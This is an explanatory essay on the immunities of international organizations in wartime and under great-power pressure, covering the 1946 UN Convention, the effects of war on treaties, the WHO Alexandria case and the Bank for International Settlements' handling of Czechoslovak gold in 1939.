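# International organizations' immunities in war and under great-power pressure

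## What are an international organization's immunities, and who enforces them?

An international organization, such as the United Nations, is a body that states create by treaty, with its own organs and a legal identity separate from its members. Its offices, staff, files and money are all within reach of some state, whose police could search the offices and whose courts could seize the money. States therefore promise not to use much of their ordinary power over the organizations they create. These promises are harder to uphold when members go to war with one another or when a powerful member decides that the organization is in its way.

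An international organization's two main protections are immunity and inviolability. Immunity exempts it from a state's courts and from coercive measures such as the seizure or freezing of assets. Inviolability bars state agents from entering, searching or seizing its premises, archives or property without its consent. The host state, where the organization has its seat or a major site, has to respect these protections most often. A treaty between the organization and its host, called a headquarters agreement, sets out the protections that apply there.

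### Why states grant immunity

An international organization has no territory of its own, so it always works on a state's territory. The legal scholar Tiina Pajuste, in *The Evolution of the Concept of Immunity of International Organisations*, traces the first grants of immunity to this difficulty. Joint bodies would achieve little if each member could apply its own laws to them at will, and the host state would have more influence over them than the other members could accept. In 1945 a memorandum of the International Labour Organization (ILO) drew three propositions from the experience of earlier decades: that no single government should be able to control or interfere with an international institution, that no country should gain by taxing funds that all the members have paid in, and that an institution should have the facilities for official business that states customarily extend to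 each other.

Some of the earliest grants of immunity were made with war in mind. An act of 1865 gave the works and staff of the European Commission of the Danube, a river authority, a status called neutrality, which all states in an armed conflict had to respect equally. Pajuste thinks the main purpose of this status was to keep the Commission's personnel safe if the member states fought each other. Such protection was far from standard. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, began with no immunity.

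Governments later borrowed the familiar rules for diplomats, but these suited international organizations poorly. Host countries are careful not to mistreat a diplomat because they fear his government will retaliate. The lawyer C. Wilfred Jenks, whom Pajuste quotes, pointed out that this threat does not work for international organizations, which host no foreign embassies that they could close. He also noted that a diplomat hardly needs protection from the state that sent him, whereas an international official may need it most against his own country.

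The modern justification for international organizations' immunities is that the organizations need them to do their work. The International Court of Justice (2025), the UN's principal judicial organ, explained this in an advisory opinion on Israel's obligations towards UN bodies in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. States have sovereign immunity because they are legally equal, whereas the UN and its staff are protected only to safeguard their work. The Court quoted a 1945 drafting record stating that no member may "hinder in any way the working of the Organization".

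### What the 1946 Convention protects

Article 104 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) gives the organization legal capacity in the territory of each member, and Article 105 gives it the privileges and immunities its purposes require. Neither article lists these privileges and immunities, but the General Assembly did so in the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), to which 162 states are now parties.

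Section 2 of the Convention gives the UN, its property and its assets, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", immunity from every form of legal process. This immunity also covers money that a commercial bank holds for the UN in a third country. The UN can expressly waive immunity in a particular case, but even then no court may enforce a judgment against UN assets.

Section 3 makes UN premises inviolable and prohibits the search, requisition, confiscation or expropriation of UN property, whether ordered by a minister, a judge or a parliament. It has no exception for combat. Section 4 also makes the UN's archives inviolable, along with every document it owns or holds.

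Section 5 lets the UN hold funds, gold or currency of any kind and move them between countries, free of "financial controls, regulations or moratoria of any kind". The UN must give due regard to a member's objections, but only as far as it can without harming its own interests. Other provisions exempt it from direct taxes and customs duties and forbid censorship of its official correspondence.

Staff have more limited protection. Section 18 gives officials immunity only for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, so a clerk who causes a car accident on a day off can be taken to court like anyone else. It also exempts officials from tax on their UN salaries and from national service, and entitles them to the same help as diplomats in getting home during an international crisis. Only the Secretary-General and the most senior officials have full diplomatic status. The Secretary-General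 has both the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN.

The Charter limits the UN's immunity to what its purposes require, but section 2 of the Convention has no such limit, and courts have generally followed the Convention. Pajuste describes a Belgian case in which a man sought compensation for abuses he attributed to UN troops in the Congo. He argued that the Charter's limit applied, and he pointed to section 29 of the Convention, under which the UN must provide another way to settle private claims. A Brussels court dismissed his claim against the UN in 1966, although the UN had offered him no such procedure, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1969. The appeals court held that judges would exceed their authority if they decided for themselves which of the agreed immunities were necessary.

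Headquarters agreements add details specific to each host state. A United Nations study for the International Law Commission records that the UN concluded an interim arrangement with Switzerland in 1946 and signed a headquarters agreement with the United States on 26 June 1947. Switzerland hosts so many organizations that its Permanent Mission to the United Nations publishes a guide to the resulting privileges, *Privileges & immunities* (2020). The International Court of Justice treats whether to host an organization's seat as a sovereign decision, and holds that UN activities on a state's territory depend on that state's consent.

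Organizations outside the UN family get their immunities from their own legal instruments, sometimes from several. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, a bank for central banks, has a 1930 charter that expressly covers time of war. The BIS also relies on a protocol on its immunities that 16 governments signed in Brussels in 1936, a 1987 headquarters agreement with Switzerland, and separate agreements for its offices elsewhere.

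### The League of Nations and its working arrangement

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had a much weaker legal basis for its immunities. Article 7 of the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) placed the seat at Geneva, gave officials "diplomatic privileges and immunities" while on League business, and made the League's buildings inviolable. It did not define these terms or mention the League's archives, its bank accounts or lawsuits against it. The article also allowed the League's Council to move the seat elsewhere at any time.

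An exchange of letters with Switzerland filled some of the gaps. The Swiss Federal Council's *Procès-verbal de la séance du 15 juillet 1921* (1921), the minutes of the cabinet meeting that approved the terms, described them as a provisional *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, which either side could ask to revise at any time. The archives and premises were inviolable, which for the premises meant that no agent of public authority could enter on official business without the consent of the League's Secretariat or, for its own premises, of the International Labour Office. Switzerland gave senior staff the same treatment as diplomats in Bern, and gave technical and manual staff immunity for official acts only. The Secretariat wanted more for its Swiss employees than the government would grant, and the letter left most of their status unsettled.

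The Swiss Federal Council also noted that when a foreign state claims immunity in Switzerland, a claimant can still try to sue it in its own courts. The League had no territory and therefore no courts, so nobody could sue it anywhere without its consent. The Council called this abnormal and urged the League to choose a court, preferably in Geneva, to hear claims against it.

In a second arrangement in 1926, this time approved by the League's Council, Switzerland recognized that in principle no one could sue the League in Swiss courts without the League's express consent. Pajuste calls this the first explicit immunity for the League itself rather than its staff. The 1921 letter had conceded nearly the same point, but the Swiss more or less admitted that they based that concession on the spirit of the Covenant and "not the letter". The League thus had a general treaty promise, but in practice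 its protections depended heavily on the goodwill of one small host country.

### Who enforces the promises

Member states normally enforce an international organization's immunities. A state that joins the 1946 Convention must be able to give effect to it under its own law, and from then on its judges dismiss lawsuits against the UN and its police stay out of UN premises. The United States had already given designated organizations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments at the end of 1945. Enforcement by member states works well against private claimants and overzealous local officials, but it works badly when the national government itself is the problem, because the protection then depends on the authorities it is supposed to restrain.

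In that case, the organization first protests, then seeks talks. The International Court of Justice regards consultation and negotiation as part of each member's duty to co-operate with the UN, so a government that refuses to discuss a dispute breaches that duty. Section 30 of the United Nations Convention also lets the two sides agree on another method of settlement, such as arbitration, in which they accept the ruling of a panel they have chosen. Such agreement is usually hard to reach during a dispute.

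Failing that, section 30 sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. Only states can be parties to an ordinary case there, so the UN cannot sue a member. It has to request an advisory opinion, which is the Court's answer to a legal question. The General Assembly and the Security Council can request one on any legal question. Other UN organs and specialized agencies need the Assembly's authorization and can ask only about matters within their own work. Advisory opinions are not normally binding, but under section 30 the UN and the member concerned accept the opinion as decisive. In *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations* (1947), the jurist Josef Kunz called the result "advisory, but binding". The clause was one of the few parts of the Convention that delegates argued over in 1946. They apparently accepted the immunity from suit without controversy.

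The UN has no police to enforce a binding answer. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, a party that wins a case can ask the Security Council to act on the judgment, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action. The article does not cover advisory opinions.

In 2025, the International Court of Justice found by ten votes to one that Israel must ensure full respect for the inviolability of UN premises, including those of the UN's agency for Palestine refugees. Israel's foreign ministry replied on social media that it "categorically rejects" the opinion (UN News, *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory*, 2025). Such an opinion can increase diplomatic pressure on a state that breaches immunity, since other UN members can cite it, but it cannot physically protect the premises.

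### Four routes of pressure

A government can put pressure on an international organization without forcing its way into the organization's premises. It can do this in four ways, and immunity protects much better against some than others. Suppose, for example, that thirty states have set up a Vaccine Reserve by treaty, with a warehouse in one of them and a director who decides where the stocks go in an epidemic.

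In an *open breach*, the simplest case, a state does something to the organization that it has promised not to do. In the example, the host's police enter the warehouse at night and take the vaccine to give to the national army. The law on such an act is usually clear, and everyone can see who is responsible. Protest, arbitration and advisory opinions exist mainly for this situation.

A more discreet government turns to *action against things it controls*. It leaves the organization alone and uses its ordinary authority over those the organization depends on, such as banks, suppliers and the government's own nationals. A member whose factories make the Reserve's refrigeration equipment might forbid them to sell it spare parts. The vaccine would then spoil even though nobody had sued the Reserve or entered its premises. Such action can also be an open breach. For example, ordering a private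 bank to freeze a UN account would plainly violate the 1946 Convention. The treatment of nationals has also long been contentious. In 1946 the United States made reservations about exempting its own citizens on the UN's staff from income tax and national service.

An organization can also suffer *capture from within*, in which a state or group of states gains control of its leadership. For example, the Reserve's members might elect a director who owes the post to one bloc, and shipments might begin to go to that bloc first. Immunity does little to prevent this, and may even shelter the captured leadership from outside scrutiny. A captured director can also give up the organization's protections, by consenting to a search, which lifts inviolability, or by waiving immunity. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments, and forbids governments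 to try to influence them, but it depends on their willingness to comply. The League of Nations faced this danger in the summer of 1940, when, according to the historian Karen Gram-Skjoldager, its Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, sought closer ties with Nazi Germany and Vichy France.

The last route is *exit, exclusion or replacement by members*. States may leave an organization, expel a rival, or build a substitute and let the old organization decline. For example, the Reserve's largest contributors could withdraw together and found a second reserve, taking their money and most of the scientists with them. The first reserve would keep all its immunities but have nothing left in its warehouse.

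Founding treaties differ on how a member can leave or be expelled. A member could leave the League of Nations on two years' notice, and the other states on its Council could vote to expel a member that had violated the League's Covenant. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and expulsion requires a recommendation from the Security Council, so a permanent member can veto its own expulsion. Under section 35 of the 1946 Convention, the Convention stays in force for a state only while that state remains a UN member, so leaving the UN would also end the state's duties under the Convention.

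## Does war suspend the treaties that create and protect an organization?

A state can end its duties to an organization by leaving it, where the rules allow. A government at war might try the quicker route of arguing that the war itself has ended or suspended the treaties on which the organization depends. How well this works depends on whether the treaty created the organization (its constituent treaty) or protects it, as a headquarters agreement or the 1946 Convention does. International lawyers have largely rejected the argument as applied to constituent treaties, but there is much less law on headquarters agreements.

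### The older view and its decline

In 1817 a British admiralty court declared that treaties are "perishable things" whose obligations are "dissipated by the first hostility". In *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, contrasts this with later, less sweeping judgments. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court held that war at most suspends treaties that set up permanent arrangements and provide for war as well as peace. In 1929 the same court listed treaty provisions that outlast the start of a war, including rules for wartime conduct, boundaries, and the right of foreigners to keep their land. It thought that war did annul treaties of alliance and friendship, and it warned that the law was "still in the making".

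Two government letters of January 1948 show how far opinion had moved. The British Foreign Office wrote that war suspended rather than ended non-political multilateral conventions, such as those on post and telegraphs, that it did so only between enemies, and that the conventions revived automatically when peace came. The US State Department took much the same view, and held that such treaties had stayed in force throughout between allies, between belligerents and neutrals, and among neutrals. On this reasoning, the treaty behind an organization with some neutral members always remains in force, even if two enemies temporarily owe each other nothing under it. The weak point is the word "non-political", since a hostile government can easily call an organization political.

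The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the main treaty about treaties, expressly left open how war affects them. The Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers, addressed the question in its resolution *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (Helsinki, 1985). Under Article 6, an organization's constituent treaty stays fully in effect even when some of its members are fighting each other. This rules out the suspension between enemies that Britain and the United States had described. However, Article 7 lets a state that is defending itself suspend any treaty incompatible with its self-defence, and the resolution does not specify whether this includes a constituent treaty. The resolution has influenced later drafting but is not binding on states.

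### The 2011 draft articles

The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2004 and adopted 18 draft articles and an annex in 2011, as its special rapporteur Lucius Caflisch recounts in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*. Article 3 sets out the basic rule that an armed conflict does not *ipso facto* (by that fact alone) end or suspend treaties, whether between enemies or between a belligerent and a state outside the war.

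The International Law Commission rejected the old assumption that treaties lapse in war, but it deliberately avoided a general presumption that they continue. It doubted that such a presumption would reflect existing law, and it feared that lawyers would draw unintended conclusions from it. Instead, it gave guidance for deciding what happens to a particular treaty.

Under the guidance, if a treaty has its own clause on armed conflict, that clause applies. If not, the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation may supply an answer. If they do not, Article 6 lists factors to weigh, including the treaty's subject matter, purpose, content and number of parties, the conflict's territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration, and, in a civil war, the degree of outside involvement. The number of parties matters for organizations because the Commission wanted to limit the effect of a war on treaties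 with many parties that are not fighting.

The annex then lists twelve categories of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue, in whole or in part, during war. Category (j) covers the constituent treaties of international organizations. The Commission reasoned that such a treaty creates a legal person separate from its members, much as other treaties create a permanent status for a territory or a boundary. It found "scant evidence" of contrary modern practice. Iraq and Iran, for example, both kept their seats in the UN's plenary bodies while they fought each other in the 1980s.

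Each category in the annex creates only a presumption, which a state can try to rebut. The presumption also offers limited protection, because the Commission left each organization's own rules to govern whether members at war keep taking part, whether activities stop during the conflict, and whether the organization dissolves. An organization's constituent treaty could therefore survive a war during which its governing council never met.

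A state that wants to end or suspend a treaty because of a conflict must notify the other parties. They may object within a reasonable time, and if one does, the states concerned must look for a peaceful settlement. A state can also lose this right through its own conduct. A member that knows how the war affects the treaty but keeps paying its dues and sending delegates would have trouble arguing later that the war had suspended its membership.

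Two further articles depend on who started the war. Under Article 14, a state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty, but only as far as the treaty is incompatible with its defence. It may not end the treaty on this ground or set aside rules made for wartime, such as the Geneva Conventions. Article 15 bars an aggressor from ending, leaving or suspending a treaty because of the war it began, if it would benefit from doing so.

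Both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves. The Commission relies on the UN Security Council to decide who the aggressor is, and accepts that the matter stays "in limbo" until the Council does so. A permanent member of the Council can veto a finding against itself, so Article 15 offers the least help against the most powerful states.

### Objections to the articles

The most serious objection concerns the evidence. The Commission concedes that state practice on the subject is hard to identify, that governments are unlikely to supply much more of it, and that the annex draws particularly on United States practice and generations of legal writers. It replies that practice is firm in some areas, such as treaties creating permanent regimes. This supports the case for constituent treaties only if they are comparable to permanent regimes, and the comparison is imperfect. States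 have little more to do once a boundary between them is drawn, whereas an organization needs its members to keep paying, voting and admitting its staff.

Another dispute is over civil wars. The 1985 resolution covered only conflicts between states, but the Commission included internal conflicts too, on the grounds that they are now more common and can disrupt treaties just as much. It recognized that this might unsettle treaty relations by giving a government facing a rebellion an excuse to drop its obligations. To reduce that risk, it required the fighting to be "protracted" and made the degree of outside involvement a factor. It also stated that a typical civil war should not call a state's treaties into question.

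Governments and members of the Commission also disagreed about whether to ask what the parties had intended. The Commission did not make intention a separate test, noting that drafters rarely reveal what they want to happen to the treaty in a war, and that when they do, they usually put it in a clause of the treaty.

The articles are not a treaty, and as of July 2015 states had concluded no convention based on them, according to the International Law Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*. A court can use them as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, but a government may dispute that any particular article reflects customary law.

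### Why headquarters agreements fall outside the articles

Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form". This includes treaties between states that an organization has also joined. It excludes a headquarters agreement between one state and one organization, and the Commission's commentary confirms that this exclusion was intentional. The most detailed modern text on war and treaties therefore does not cover the main document protecting an organization from its host.

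The Commission thought that including organizations would make the articles too complex for too little benefit, because organizations "rarely if ever engage in armed conflict". This is true, but a host state's war can harm an organization that takes no part in the fighting. The Commission acknowledged that a war between states could affect an organization as a third party, and that some of the articles might then apply by analogy. It left the question for possible future work.

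The exclusion also appears to extend to the duties that a member owes directly to the UN under the 1946 Convention. Even when an organization is a party to a multilateral treaty, the articles apply only to the duties that states owe each other under it. The annex has no category for treaties on organizations' immunities, although the Convention might qualify as a "multilateral law-making treaty", which the annex does list.

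The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) was meant to cover agreements between states and organizations, but it needs 35 states to join before it takes effect, and in July 2025 it was still not in force. Even in force, its Article 74 would leave open how hostilities between states affect treaties, as the 1969 convention does.

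A party can still escape a treaty on the general grounds that apply to all treaties, which the 2011 articles preserve. One is a serious breach by the other side. Another is *impossibility of performance*, which requires the permanent disappearance or destruction of something indispensable for carrying out the treaty. If the loss is temporary, a party may only suspend the treaty. Impossibility rarely excuses a host, because most immunities require the host to refrain from acting. Even if bombing makes a headquarters unusable, the host can still leave the organization's archives and bank accounts alone.

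The remaining ground is a *fundamental change of circumstances*. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change, or on an impossibility, that it caused by breaching an international obligation.

War has supported a claim of changed circumstances at least once in an agreement between a state and an organization. After fighting broke out in Yugoslavia, the European Economic Community suspended trade concessions it had granted the country in a 1980 agreement. In 1998, as Kokott and Hoffmeister report in *A. Racke GMBH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz*, the European Court of Justice held that the suspension did not violate the customary rules on changed circumstances. The case is only a partial guide to headquarters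 agreements, because the organization wanted release from granting trade benefits, whereas a host state would want release from protections meant to restrain it when relations are bad.

### The duty to negotiate and give notice

The fullest judicial guidance on ending a host's relationship with an organization comes from a dispute over the World Health Organization (WHO) regional office in Alexandria. Egypt's 1978 Camp David agreement with Israel had angered other Arab states, and in May 1980 a committee of the region's members recommended moving the office to Amman, Jordan. WHO members disagreed about whether the organization first had to follow Section 37 of its 1951 agreement with Egypt, which allowed either side to request a revision and, if a year of talks failed, to end the agreement on two years' notice.

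The disagreement centred on the word "revise". Some members thought it covered only changes to particular clauses, so Section 37 did not apply to removing the office. Others thought it covered ending the whole arrangement. They traced the wording to talks between Switzerland and the ILO, in which Switzerland had wanted a right to terminate and the ILO had not. The two sides had compromised by allowing termination only after negotiation.

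The International Court of Justice advised in *Interpretation of Agreement* (1980) that Egypt and the WHO had certain duties whichever reading of the agreement was right. They had to consult in good faith on the conditions for a move. If the WHO decided to move, they had to negotiate an orderly transfer that did as little harm as possible to its work and to Egypt's interests. Whichever side wanted the move had to give reasonable notice. The Court voted twelve to one. According to its summary of the case, the dissenter, Judge Morozov, objected that the Court was becoming involved in a political conflict and had replaced the WHO's questions with its own.

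The Court derived these duties from Egypt's membership of the WHO, general international law and the agreements between Egypt and the WHO. A host therefore cannot escape them because of a gap in its headquarters agreement. The Court did not fix a notice period, which depends on the circumstances, but it mentioned the twelve-month minimum in the law of treaties as one indication. It also observed that the WHO would need its full privileges and immunities during the move. This is perhaps the most useful point for an organization whose host has turned against it, because a government that has given notice must still keep its police out of the premises until the organization has moved.

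Egypt was not at war with the WHO's other members in 1980, so applying the opinion to wartime is an inference. The Alexandria office's history suggests that war can override such careful procedures. An earlier international health bureau had worked in the same city, but a special service of the Egyptian health ministry took over its work from December 1940 until the end of the Second World War.

### Clauses that free states in war and clauses that bind them

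Treaty drafters can avoid much of this uncertainty by dealing with war in the text, and some have chosen to free the parties. Under Article 89 of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the treaty does not affect the "freedom of action" of states affected by a war, "whether as belligerents or as neutrals". A state that declares a national emergency and notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gets the same freedom. The Convention also established ICAO and provides for its staff's immunities. On its wording, Article 89 applies to those provisions too.

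On 30 June 2025, ICAO's Council found that Russia had breached the Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. It was the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia argues that the Convention's war clause, Article 89, makes the Convention inapplicable during armed conflict and that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction. If the Court agrees, the clause will have removed ICAO's power to judge its members' wartime conduct, as well as the members' own duties.

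The Council had read the clause more narrowly, as covering force that complies with the UN Charter and operations that comply with the laws of war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, goes further, arguing that an aggressor cannot use Article 89 at all. He reasons that if Article 15 of the 2011 articles stops an aggressor from gaining by suspending a treaty, the aggressor should not gain the same advantage from an exception within the treaty. The argument is attractive, but the Commission's commentary on Article 15 allows for treaties that set out "particular rules" on the matter, and Russia could say that Article 89 is such a rule. Pezzano doubts that the argument would decide this case, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

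Trade law has a similar exception. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in time of war or another international emergency. The phrase appears to leave the decision to the state invoking it. In 2019, however, a World Trade Organization panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could check for itself whether such an emergency existed.

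Other treaties bind states more explicitly in wartime. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes an embassy's archives inviolable "at any time", which the negotiators added to make clear that the protection continues in armed conflict. If two states break off relations, each must still protect the other's embassy, "even in case of armed conflict". The BIS's charter also explicitly covers time of war. The 1946 Convention has no such phrase, but it has no wartime exception either. In 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the Convention's rule on UN premises in a territory where there was an armed conflict.

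An interwar agreement on international waterways stays in force during a war, but only as far as the rights and duties of belligerents and neutrals permit. Under such a clause, an organization has to argue over each protection separately.

### A worked example

Suppose that two of the thirty members of the imaginary Vaccine Reserve, State A and State B, go to war while its host stays neutral. None of the Reserve's treaties has a provision on war. Under the 2011 articles, its constituent treaty presumably stays in force among all thirty members, including between A and B. If B attacked first, A might have the right to suspend a duty that interferes with its defence, such as letting the Reserve's lorries cross a military zone, but this would not justify seizing the vaccine on board. B would not have that right, though it would probably claim to be the victim. The Reserve's own rules determine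 whether both countries' delegates go on voting.

At this stage the war hardly affects the headquarters agreement. The host is not at war with anyone and must still leave the warehouse alone. But it also acquires duties as a neutral, which the 2011 articles leave intact, and it may want assurances that neither side will use the Reserve's premises for military purposes.

Now suppose the host joins the war on A's side. B becomes its enemy, but the Reserve does not. The host could argue that the members chose it for its neutrality, and that losing it is a fundamental change of circumstances. Neutrality may well have been an essential basis of the agreement. Yet the change has not radically transformed the host's duties, since it still only has to keep out of the warehouse, leave the stocks alone and let the staff work. These duties would be more inconvenient, which is not enough. If the host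 joined the war through an act of aggression, it could not rely on the change at all.

The host has a better case for narrow restrictions. By analogy with the rule on self-defence, it might be allowed to stop the Reserve from sending coded messages to B if these put the host's troops at risk. If the host wanted the Reserve to leave, it would have to negotiate and give reasonable notice, and the Reserve would keep its immunities while it moved. If the headquarters agreement had a clause like Egypt's Section 37, a year of failed talks and two years' notice would give the Reserve three years to get its vaccine out.

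## Did the Bank for International Settlements keep its immunity when war came?

In June 1939 the British government told Parliament that it could not keep Czechoslovak gold from Germany because of the immunity of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). In September, when Britain entered the Second World War, the government decided that this immunity did not fully bind it, even though the BIS's founders had promised in writing that the bank's protection would continue in wartime rather than leaving the question to general treaty law.

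### An immunity written for wartime

Governments created the BIS at a conference in The Hague in January 1930, mainly to handle Germany's First World War reparations. Its founders were the central banks of Belgium, France, Germany, Britain, Italy and Japan, together with a group of American commercial banks that included J. P. Morgan. It opened in Basel that May. The BIS's *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements* (1997) describes how reparations stopped within about two years, after which the BIS relied on business between central banks. It took their deposits and bought, sold and shipped gold for them, and their governors met in Basel every month.

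The BIS had no vault. When a central bank deposited gold with it in London, the Bank of England held the gold in an account under the BIS's name. If the gold was earmarked, the depositor could demand the same bars back.

Article 10 of the *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) made the BIS, its property and everything entrusted to it "immune in time of peace and in time of war". The immunity covered expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation, and any ban or limit on moving gold or currency across a border. The charter has the force of Swiss law. In the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), Switzerland promised the other six signatories not to repeal or amend the charter without their agreement. The other governments made a similar promise in Article X of the Hague agreement with Germany.

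Six years later the governments decided that these articles "only imperfectly" expressed what they had meant. Sixteen of them drew up the Brussels Protocol of 30 July 1936, whose English text appears in the Polish law gazette Dziennik Ustaw as *Protokół o interpretacji artykułu X układu z Niemcami* (1938). Its main addition extended the immunity of assets on the BIS's own premises to gold and other assets that a third party had entrusted to the BIS and that another institution was holding on the BIS's instructions. This was essential because the BIS had no vault. Britain ratified the Protocol in 1937. The United States was not among the sixteen.

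### The Czechoslovak gold

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. The next day the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, told the House of Commons that the government had asked the Bank of England to consult it before making any exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold, according to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates. A bill of 21 March, the *Czecho-Slovakia (Restrictions on Banking Accounts) Act, 1939* (1939), then held up payments and gold transfers from Czechoslovak accounts in Britain. By June the Act had blocked about £16 million in assets.

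The Act did not apply to gold that Czechoslovakia's central bank had entrusted to the BIS. After the occupation, the Czechoslovak bank ordered the BIS to transfer 23.1 tonnes of it, or 1,845 bars, to an account that the BIS kept in London for the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. These figures come from the BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997). According to a press article republished by the website CIBUK, armed German soldiers arrived at the Czechoslovak bank, and its directors sent two transfer orders under threat of death.

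The Evening Post's *Obliged to Act* (1939) reported that BIS officials said they had to comply because the order bore the correct signature. The BIS's president, the Dutch banker Johan Willem Beyen, called the transfer "purely a technical matter" and said that nobody had applied pressure, according to the newspaper report *Czech Gold*. But if the directors signed under threat, their signature was not evidence that they consented to the transfer.

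The order reached London on 21 March. In its history of the war years, the Bank of England describes a request to move about £5.6 million in gold from the BIS's No. 2 account to its No. 17 account. The Bank's staff were "fairly sure" that No. 2 was Czechoslovak, and they believed, less certainly, that No. 17 was the Reichsbank's. They moved most of the gold that day and a little more on 22 March, the date the BIS gives for the whole transfer. By the end of the month the Reichsbank's account was empty. About £4 million of the gold had gone to the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and the rest to buyers in London. Czechoslovakia physically recovered its looted monetary gold only in 1982, according to Michalek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*.

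There was a brief chance to intervene. Montagu Norman, who was a BIS director because he was governor of the Bank of England, told colleagues on 22 March that the governor of the Bank of France had telephoned with two proposals. The two governors could press their finance ministries to protest jointly to the BIS's president, and they could ask him themselves to transfer no Czechoslovak assets before the next board meeting. Norman declined both. He thought it "wrong and dangerous" for the BIS's future if a director tried, for political reasons, to influence a decision that belonged to its president.

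The French government also approached London directly and was told that the matter was for the BIS to decide. Simon later told Parliament that the Bank of England had learned of this exchange on 24 March (Hansard). The transfer between accounts was complete by then, but the Reichsbank was still disposing of the gold, so a prompt request to the BIS might have saved some of it.

Newspapers disclosed the affair in May, and the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, dismissed the story as a "mare's nest". Simon conceded on 23 May that the Treasury had heard indirectly of the Reichsbank's attempt to get the gold. He said he would have refused permission if he had had the power, but that the Protocols ruled out any intervention. He added that London would not stay the world's banking centre for long if its banks disobeyed their customers' orders (Hansard). Press cuttings in the US Treasury Secretary's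 *Diary* (1939) include a *Financial News* report that none of the nine speakers in a debate on 26 May approved of the transfer.

Simon consulted the Law Officers, the government's legal advisers, and gave his full answer on 5 June (Hansard). He said the government was "precluded by the terms of the Protocols of 1930 and 1936" from preventing the Bank of England, by legislation or otherwise, from carrying out the BIS's instructions. Even if the new Act had required Treasury consent to such a transfer, withholding it would have broken a treaty.

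The government's reading of the text was reasonable. The immunity covered restrictions on moving gold, and the Brussels Protocol extended it to gold that others held for the BIS. But the government never tested its interpretation. Harold Macmillan, then a backbench MP, twice asked whether Britain could take the matter to the arbitral tribunal named in the 1930 Convention, perhaps by bringing a case against Switzerland for allowing the BIS's action. Simon, speaking without the article in front of him, replied that as far as he knew there was no legal dispute to settle.

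The immunity also explains less than Simon implied. It limited what governments could do to the BIS, but it neither required the BIS to obey an order from an occupied capital nor forbade its directors to ask for a delay. No treaty obliged Norman to refuse to ask for one; he refused because of his view of how directors should behave.

Parliament did not have all the facts, either. Simon told MPs that the Bank of England did not know whose gold it held for the BIS. Norman had told him this in a letter that avoided his question about whether the gold was still there. The Bank may not have been formally told who the owners were, but its staff had confidently guessed on the day of the transfer.

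Norman's loyalty to the BIS's independence continued after March. On 1 June the BIS ordered the sale or shipment of about £860,000 in gold that the Reichsbank had sent to London. This time the Bank of England consulted Simon, who wanted the Law Officers' opinion. The BIS complained that the delay would cause inconvenience, and the Bank of England carried out the order without waiting for the opinion. The Law Officers later upheld its action.

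### Britain's reversal in September 1939

On 4 September, the day after Britain declared war, Norman wrote to Sir Richard Hopkins, a senior Treasury official, that he understood the government no longer considered itself bound to observe the BIS's full immunities in wartime. He would accept such a decision, but he called it "quite at variance" with the usual interpretation. Britain had never publicly questioned the immunities. It had signed and ratified the Brussels Protocol, and its own Law Officers had defended the immunities only months before. Neutral states would be surprised, and enemy propagandists could say that Britain disregarded international agreements whenever convenient.

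The Treasury did not answer these arguments directly. Hopkins instead sent Norman the government's decision, which had six points:

1. The Bank of England should not act on a BIS order that it thought might benefit the enemy.
2. It should not act on any BIS order without consulting the Treasury.
3. The Treasury would authorize an order only if satisfied that it was unlikely to benefit the enemy.
4. In the case of an order then pending, the Treasury would find out what the BIS was prepared to say about who owned the assets.
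5. The Bank should meanwhile treat that order as stopped.
6. Britain would assure neutral countries that it would authorize orders shown to be on their behalf, once the Treasury was satisfied about ownership.

Norman agreed to send the Treasury copies of the Bank's correspondence with the BIS, apart from routine matters.

The decision in effect required the BIS to get a licence before moving its gold out of London, and to get one it had to disclose whose gold it was. Britain did not confiscate anything. The Bank's professed ignorance of the owners had been part of the government's defence in June, but by September the government treated an unknown owner as a reason to refuse a transfer.

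The instruction openly breached Britain's promise, because the sixteen governments had extended the immunity to assets held by other institutions. It also resembles pressure in which a government acts only on things it controls, since it went to a British institution rather than to the BIS. A lawyer today could partly defend it under the self-defence rule in the 2011 draft articles, which might cover blocking transfers that would help Germany. Requiring Treasury approval for every order is harder to justify, although it may have been the only practical way to find the harmful ones. The draft articles did not exist in 1939, and the Treasury's six points contain no legal argument.

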